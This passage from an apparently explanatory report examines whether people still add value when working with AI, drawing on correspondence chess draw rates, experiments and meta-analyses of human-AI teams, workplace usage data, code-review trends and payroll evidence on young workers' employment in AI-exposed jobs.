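| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |
| 34th | from December 2024 | 100% of the games finished by August 2026 |

The dip in draws in the 32nd final is misleading, because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. If he drew the other three, about 97 per cent of the games among the remaining players were draws. In the 33rd final, the only ten wins came about because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event, and the ten players who gained those wins shared the title. By August 2026, players had finished 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final, and Tani noted that "unfortunately" they had drawn every one.

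The American player Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and no losses, though one of the wins was due to a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) called his game the canary in the coal mine for other professions. He expected accountants, doctors, artists, lawyers and taxi drivers, among others, to come under stress within a decade.

Edwards had once won games by doing more research than his opponents. In one game he reached a position from a well-known opening book. The book gave only a line that the engines of the time rated highly because it left White a pawn up, although Black could always draw. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that at first seemed to lose a piece. He described it as "human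 inspired and computer confirmed".

Edwards says that neural-network engines changed everything, and in 2023 he dated the change to the previous two years. The draw rates suggest a slower decline, since players were already drawing 88 per cent of their games in the final that began in 2011. Older engines and huge databases of past games had already made this kind of contest very hard to win, and the new engines seem to have completed the decline.

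### Could people still be adding something?

The best case for the human player comes from people who have worked closely with engines. In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, Nastasio (2018) interviewed Wolff Morrow, then one of the ten highest-rated correspondence players in the United States, who was still using a computer he had bought in 2008. Morrow thought that a player with a powerful machine could reach a fairly decent rating by copying the engine's moves, but could not reach the top. He played out the engine's suggestions, judged the resulting positions, then made it examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered at first. He went through candidate moves by type, first all the pawn moves, then all the knight moves, and so on. He did not always choose the move the engine rated highest.

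Edwards thought people's main remaining hope might be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked together. In the 32nd final he spent 37 moves getting his opponent, Sergey Osipov, to advance a pawn to the square Edwards wanted. He believed he could then force the pawn one square further, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. Edwards may well have understood something that the engines did not, but it did not win him the game.

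This makes it hard to tell whether people still contribute. The Elo system, which chess organisations use for ratings, turns a difference of D points between two players into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If adding a person makes a team 50 rating points stronger than the engine alone, the team should score 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57 per cent, against the engine. If no games are drawn, that means about 57 wins in 100 games. Now suppose the team still wins 57 per cent of the decisive games, but the share of draws rises. The last column of the table shows roughly how many games the team would have to play for its lead to reach twice the random error in its score, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously.

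| Games drawn | Team's score | Apparent lead in Elo points | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.1% | 50 | 190 |
| 50% | 53.6% | 25 | 390 |
| 90% | 50.7% | 5 | 1,950 |
| 95% | 50.4% | 2.5 | 3,900 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 0 | no number is enough |

A finalist plays 16 games over two or three years. Even if the team did better than the table assumes and won every decisive game, it would score only 52.5 per cent if 95 per cent of games were drawn. That score looks like a rating lead of 17 points.

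Draws become more common as players make fewer mistakes, even without computers. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. So a run of draws in correspondence chess might mean that the human players have stopped contributing and let evenly matched engines play, or that they still improve the moves but the engines' own moves are already good enough to draw.

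Correspondence finals could not settle this even if they produced more wins, because every entrant is a team, and one team might beat another because it had better hardware or put in more hours. The obvious test is to enter an unaided engine. Someone in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, proposed running Stockfish for three minutes per move in ICCF events and predicted that it would draw every game, but knew nobody willing to try. Another option is to start games from positions that already favour one side. According to the same discussion, engine developers do this because they can no longer tell which program is better from games with balanced openings.

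Which explanation is right hardly matters to the result of a game. If an engine can draw with anyone without human help, a person can't raise the score by improving its moves, but can lose the game by entering the wrong one. Morrow thought in 2018 that a careful player would soon be able to prepare a set of openings and never lose.

### What carries over from chess to work

Chess shows that people can be useful to a machine that is already better than they are, though that usefulness can end. According to Nastasio, engines overtook the best human players in about 2005. If the players' accounts are right, people went on improving the engines' results for at least three years after that in ninety-minute games, and for at least twelve in games that allowed days per move. So Cowen was right that losing to the machine did not make people useless straight away, and his critics were right that the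 partnership would not last.

People stopped adding value to human-computer chess teams even though AI was not close to human level in general. People can therefore lose their value at one task while AI in general stays at an intermediate level. Whether they stay valuable overall then depends on how many other tasks still need them and how easily they can switch.

The number of years does not apply to other work. The clear rules and results that Cowen's reviewers pointed to also let a developer have two versions of a chess program play each other thousands of times and keep the better one. Nobody can score a program for negotiating contracts this way, and the law and clients' needs keep changing. Progress should therefore be slower in most jobs than in chess, though we can't infer from this how much slower.

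Edwards's warning also overlooks that once both sides in a chess game stop making mistakes, neither can do better than a draw, so further improvement is worthless. Very few jobs are like that. When two hospitals both get better at diagnosing patients, their gains don't cancel out, and a slightly better drug is still worth having. The draw rates therefore show that there is little left to win in correspondence chess, but not that the players' skills would be useless where better results are still valuable.

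Entries for the preliminary round of the correspondence chess world championship rose by almost 23 per cent in 2026, according to Tani, although the number of players in another class of ICCF tournament had fallen by 8 per cent the year before. Nobody buys the moves of a correspondence game, and people who play for enjoyment can carry on whether or not they improve the engine's moves. However, an employer who pays somebody to check a machine's output would eventually ask what the checks are worth.

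The law may give the employer a reason to keep paying the human. Nobody is liable for a bad chess move, so Kasparov could joke that only the moves count. If a hospital misreads a scan, the patient can ask who approved the reading, and regulators may insist that a doctor approve it even when the doctor no longer makes it more accurate. That would preserve the doctor's job, but not for the reason Cowen gave when he held up ZackS as a model.

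## Experiments on people working with AI

A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors still improve a program's readings needs three scores: doctors alone, the program alone, and doctors using the program. Many studies of augmentation don't test the AI alone, so they can show that AI helps people but not that people add anything to the AI, which is what an employer paying for human checks needs to know. Regan's figures for freestyle chess also lacked a score for the program alone. Experimenters can often get this score by giving the AI the same tasks as the people.

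The two comparisons can give opposite results, as in an experiment described in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified pictures of birds, with help on both tasks from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
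| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people with AI did 4 points worse than the AI did by itself. By the earlier calculation about overrides, they spoiled 4 more answers per 100 than they corrected. With the birds, they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Without the AI-only column, the reviews would look like the greater success, because AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points there and by only 9 points with the birds.

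Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that a person working with AI does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" to mean that the combination does better than either alone. Augmentation is enough where the law or the customer requires a person anyway. Where neither does, an employer who cares only about quality needs synergy to justify keeping a person.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

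Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

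The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The team beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which fits the critical level of skill in Cowen's account of chess. If they are right, gains will turn into losses on many tasks as AI improves, unless people also get better at judging its answers. The figures support this prediction only indirectly, because they compare different tasks rather than following any one task as AI improves.

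The kind of task mattered too. Teams fell 0.27 short of the better performer when participants chose among fixed options, but did 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. It may be because people can supply the idea for a text while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final one. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the job in advance.

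These averages may understate what practised teams can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. People who never find out which of their overrides were mistakes can't learn a program's weaknesses as the two ZackS players did. The evidence for this explanation is thin so far, because experiments with feedback showed only tentative signs of higher synergy.

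The original team has repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents find new papers, read them and extract the results.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
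| People with AI against the better of person or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The margins of error overlap, so the larger shortfall in 2026 doesn't show that teams have got worse. That shortfall also depends on a few unusual experiments and falls to 0.20 without them. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work, so individual figures may be wrong. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of papers showed the same pattern. Teams did somewhat better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

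Fewer than 9 per cent of the results in the 2026 analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most of the literature on people working with generative AI therefore can't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have done alone.

### Does AI help the people who use it?

The best-known evidence that AI makes workers more productive comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents with and without it over the same period. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. A staggered rollout is weaker evidence than random assignment, because the agents who went first may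 have differed from the rest. The assistant used a language model older than ChatGPT, and the study did not compare the assisted agents with the model answering customers by itself.

A randomised trial found the opposite for experienced programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, whereas economists had predicted they would take 39 per cent less time.

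The slowdown may not apply to many other programmers. These developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects had strict quality standards and averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues said that AI could be useful in other settings and that later models might speed up the same developers.

METR (2026) ran a new trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less. Both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those asked said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

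Holding back tasks hides some of the benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25 per cent. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the remaining ones benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 17 per cent. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

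Beginners don't always benefit from AI either. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience practical tasks over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

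With so few successes, the researchers could easily have missed a substantial effect in either direction. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

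This work had to be done by hand, so people were essential even though the AI gave them little measurable help. The synergy averages that Vaccaro and colleagues report exclude tasks like these because there is no score for the AI working alone. The averages therefore omit some of the work in which people are hardest to replace.

Better advice also has to reach the patient or customer to do any good. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 103 clinicians at 16 facilities in Kenya, about half of whom had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured AI but was still compatible with no effect. Because about 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, even excellent advice could have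 improved the result only slightly.

### When the AI also works alone

Several medical trials have scored people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it, so access to a model that was much better at diagnosing these cases hardly helped the physicians.

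*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases to test whether a better way for clinicians and AI to work together would help. The system had the clinician and the AI assess each case separately, then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians scored 75 per cent without AI, 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first, and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the clinicians who used it, so the trial found no sign that clinicians improved on the AI's own performance.

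The separate opinions were not always independent. The AI's own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when the clinician answered first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI answered first. The AI had apparently been influenced by the clinician's answer. Cowen's freestyle players looked for positions where their programs disagreed, a method that fails if one adviser tends to repeat the other.

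Newer models have not removed the problem. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, later updated with 2026 models), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans for real but disguised consultations. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI but worse than many AI systems alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model, and they often left out its good suggestions.

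If the physicians had included everything the model suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model as they used it, so they knew things the model had missed. However, the scoring rewards completeness, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict about omissions. A physician who doesn't write down routine advice loses points that a model gets by listing everything. Without a physician, the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system.

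Physicians can also accept too much advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who were wrong accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34 per cent when it did not. But those who were right resisted wrong advice 35 per cent of the time when it had a citation and 92 per cent when it did not. If the citations caused both differences, they do more good than harm only when the AI is right in more than about 57 per cent of these disagreements.

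In forecasting, a weaker partner can still be useful. The AI system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched top human forecasters on a standard test, and combining its forecasts with the market consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who makes the same errors as they do.

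Suppose an AI's forecasts have an average squared error of 1 and a person's have 4, and neither leans consistently too high or too low. If their mistakes are unrelated and a combined forecast gives the AI a weight of w, its error is

w² + 4(1 − w)²

A simple average (w = 0.5) has an error of 1.25, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI a weight of 0.8 reduces the error to 0.8, which is better than either the AI or the person alone. So a person who is much worse than the AI can still improve its forecasts if that person's opinion gets the right weight. But the benefit shrinks as the person's errors become more like the AI's, and in this example it disappears once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5. The physicians in the medical trials had to choose the weights themselves, case by case, and those who left out good suggestions gave the AI too little weight.

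Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid elite debaters to prepare for written conversations about political issues. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The debaters then spent about eight hours studying and practising against the AI, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed.

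These experiments compare people with AI, so they don't directly measure what the two would achieve together. But they suggest that a campaigner who rewrote every message at human speed and length would lose the AI's advantage. Someone who only checked the AI's facts might reduce that advantage much less, and might be worth having for reasons other than persuasion.

METR's developer trials had no AI-only condition, so they do not show whether developers using AI did better than the AI could have done alone.

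### Did beginners or experts gain more?

Cowen predicted that the gains would go to people who work well with machines. In customer support, the less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents gained little. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of generative AI tended to find the same. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60 to 85 per cent among non-specialists and from 67 to 83 per cent among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they had less room for improvement. This pattern may not hold generally, since lack of knowledge was only one of the difficulties Hong's beginners had.

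These experiments don't refute Cowen, because being good with machines is different from being good at the task, as ZackS showed. A proper test would measure the two skills separately, and the available evidence on skill with AI is weak. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians who used AI did much better than those who didn't, but they had chosen to use it and may have differed in other ways. The number of messages those physicians sent didn't predict success, and neither did how much Hong's participants used language models, but people can use a tool a lot without using it well.

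*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to Cowen's claim. It studied 26 three-person teams, 14 of which had a language model, and linked accuracy to the participants' human capital. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. But these habits were correlated with human capital, so the study can't show which of the two explains the differences in accuracy.

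The results count against a simple version of Cowen's "two nations", in which AI makes the best workers in each job pull further ahead. In customer support and stroke care, AI narrowed the performance gap between workers. Experts could still earn less, though, because if a beginner with AI does nearly as well as a veteran, the veteran's experience is no longer scarce and, by Cowen's reasoning, should bring lower pay.

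### Short tasks, old models and mistaken impressions

People are poor judges of whether AI saves them time. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have thought it took 48 minutes with AI, when it actually took about 71. Respondents to a survey published in May 2026 thought AI had doubled the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier result. Surveys like this are much better evidence of people's enthusiasm for AI than of its effect on their productivity.

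The tasks are also short. Everett's clinicians spent 10 to 12 minutes on a case, and a conversation in Hackenburg's first study lasted about 14 minutes. An experimenter has to choose the task and decide what counts as a good answer before anyone starts. People in ordinary jobs do much of this themselves, so experiments probably understate their contribution. But a two-hour test can't show whether somebody who relies on AI for years will lose the skill needed to correct it.

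Publication takes so long that the models tested are often out of date. Everett and colleagues published in 2026 on a system built with GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the support agents' assistant was even older. Better models should help people more, so the early results probably underestimate augmentation. They may overestimate synergy, because teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the person.

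None of these experiments measures effects on wages or hiring, because researchers recruit the participants and pay them whether or not they improve the result. As with the shop's faster cashiers, the 15 per cent gain in customer support doesn't show whether the company still needs all its agents.

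## AI in real workplaces: usage, output and employment

Company records cover much of what the experiments leave out, including long projects and hiring decisions. But firms choose how much AI to use, and a growing firm may start using more AI at the same time as it takes on more work. This makes it hard to tell how much of the extra work is due to the AI.

### Working with Claude or handing work over

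Since early 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its AI model Claude. Anthropic samples conversations, matches them to the tasks of particular occupations, and has Claude label how each user worked. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user gave Claude a whole task with little further input. This could be a single request ("translate this document") or a series of them, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) lists three other patterns, which count as augmentation: working on a task together over several rounds, having Claude check something, and learning. The categories are hard to separate, since a few more suggestions from the user could turn the email into joint work.

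| Edition or month of data | Claude.ai: augmentation | Claude.ai: automation | Programmatic use: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, early 2025 | 57% | 43% | – |
| September 2025 edition | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | still dominant |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | down sharply |

The early 2025 figures come from Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, as given in an online summary of Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026). The September shares for Claude.ai are calculated from the November shares and the change since the previous edition, both published by Anthropic (2026). The 53 per cent for February comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site. The June edition, the latest as of mid-November 2026, has no overall split.

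On Claude.ai, the chat service, the two kinds of use have stayed fairly close. But in programmatic use, where a company's software sends requests to Claude directly, 77 per cent of business uses were automation when Anthropic first examined them in 2025. That share fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to the way workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one as a separate task. A single instruction could therefore generate dozens of tasks without further input from the user.

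Automation can also grow as a share of all AI use while its share of chat use stays the same. Suppose 45 per cent of chat use and 77 per cent of programmatic use is automation. If programmatic use grows from a fifth of the total to half, automation rises from 51 to 61 per cent of all use, even though people use each service as they did before. Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to programmatic use.

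How much people delegate seems to depend partly on which product they use. In the June edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Claude also rated how much it had been left to decide in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and most of the difference remained when both products ran on the same class of model.

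These figures don't measure AI's effect on jobs. A manager refining a report with Claude counts as augmentation even if a junior analyst would have written that report a year earlier, and a shopkeeper asking for a translation counts as automation even if the shop never had a translator. Anthropic also classifies its own customers' behaviour with its own model, and the sample leaves out everyone who uses a competitor's AI.

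The Index offers some support for Cowen's belief that working with machines is a skill. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or about 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for task, model, country and other factors. They also delegated less and worked through more rounds with Claude. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got little out of it had probably stopped using it before six months.

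### More code and not enough reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

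AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among co-workers whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give average gains since adoption of about 14 and 18 per cent. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more. That is plausible, but developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so a busy month could also have led to more AI use.

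Developers don't seem to have raised their pull request counts by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. AI helped far more in newer parts of the code than in those dating from before 2022, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, about twenty times as much as nine months earlier. That is still little compared with a developer's salary, so the spending would be worthwhile if the extra changes were valuable.

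The number of people reviewing code rose by only half while the number of pull requests tripled. Before the mandate, at least one person reviewed 89 per cent of them, and by the end only 68 per cent. AI tools, meanwhile, went from reviewing about 19 per cent to about 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
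| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more code than ever, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. This may mean that the missing reviews would have caught little, in which case the reviewers had fallen below the critical level in Cowen's account of chess. But the share of undone changes is a crude measure. It would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that has become hard to maintain.

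He and colleagues counted changes to code, which customers never see. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to follow the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compared their later output. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the increase in commits led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not rise.

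The matching has the same weakness as He's comparison, since a developer may adopt an agent just when a big project begins. That could exaggerate the gain in commits, but it is harder to see why it would make the gain shrink so much on the way to a release. Demirer and colleagues think human work further along the chain holds releases back. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at a high value more of one could easily replace the other. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3 in a standard formula for output:

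output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the work that AI speeds up and H is the work people still do. Both start at 1, and their equal weights are illustrative. If C rises to 2.8, a 180 per cent increase, and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Without a rise in H, output can never grow by more than 26 per cent, however large C becomes. If C rises to 2.8 and H doubles, output reaches 2.27 times its original level.

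So the gains depend heavily on whether the rest of the work has to stay human. Arvind Narayanan, whose argument Underwood cited, expects that most of it will. His *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work and says AI isn't shortening the other two parts. If that is right, a developer could finish only 1.5 times as much work even if coding took no time.

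The company that He and colleagues studied is a partial counterexample, because it handed over much of the reviewing as well. Part of the delivery work can evidently shrink if a firm accepts that no person has read some of its code. A firm that makes customer support software may accept that risk, though one that makes aircraft software presumably won't. Narayanan thinks that general-purpose agents can't yet do high-stakes work without people. In his team's tests of models released over about two years, reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points while accuracy rose sharply.

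Anthropic is an extreme case of the same shortage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the AI agents its employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Business Today's account of the study, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, adds that the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. An idle agent probably costs little, so the waiting matters mainly as a sign of the shortage. If Cowen is right about scarcity, the rewards should go to people whose decisions are valuable enough to justify the wait.

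### Young workers in exposed jobs

Recent graduates have had little time to develop that kind of judgement. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups according to how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three rose by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

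Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by 4 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. This is far from mass unemployment, since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. But more than half of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022.

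The comparison with older workers rules out some other causes, such as lower demand for software, which should have hurt 45-year-old programmers too. The comparison can't rule out a cause that specifically hurts beginners in office jobs, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, adjusted for various other causes.

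| Adjustment | Relative change, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
| Remote work | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0%, not statistically significant |

Interest rates were an obvious possible explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for them hardly changes the result. However, the adjustment relies on a measure of how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, mostly through goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

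Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss. A beginner who rarely meets colleagues may learn less from them, which would make beginners less attractive to hire, and the jobs that people can do from home are often the ones exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as their payroll data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and defined "junior" by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined it by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed jobs did worse among occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work alone can't explain.

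The adjustment for education makes the most difference and is the hardest to interpret. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, employment in those jobs would have fallen even without AI. The smaller, adjusted estimate would then be better. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. If that is why employment fell, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger, unadjusted estimate is closer to the truth. The payroll data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

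The timing doesn't settle it either. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and began to lose ground in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Young workers' relative position in these occupations then fell by about 30 percentage points. The first 13 points only reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 came after ChatGPT's release and went beyond a return to normal.

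A more serious problem is that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample between 2022 and 2024, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey. The smaller figure is compatible with no change. The payroll sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, so the full 19 per cent may well not apply to the country as a whole. But the survey comparison stops in 2024, before most of the coding agents in the studies above appeared. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

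Brynjolfsson and colleagues also combined the payroll data with the automation and augmentation labels from Anthropic's Index to test whether the way people use AI matters. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of automated use in an occupation. Augmented use made no clear difference to their employment, but was associated with about 2 per cent higher employment among people aged 41 to 49. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners and complementing experienced workers. However, the result depends on the accuracy of the labels, which are based on conversations and don't show whether AI produced a report that a junior analyst would once have written.

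### What employers say about hiring

For *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, because payroll data can't show why a firm hired fewer people. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two companies said that someone had lost a job because AI eliminated the role, while about two thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Ten had hired more because of AI, mainly to install and support it. Nine had cut contract work, such as outsourced programming and customer support, which would not appear as a dismissal on the company's own payroll.

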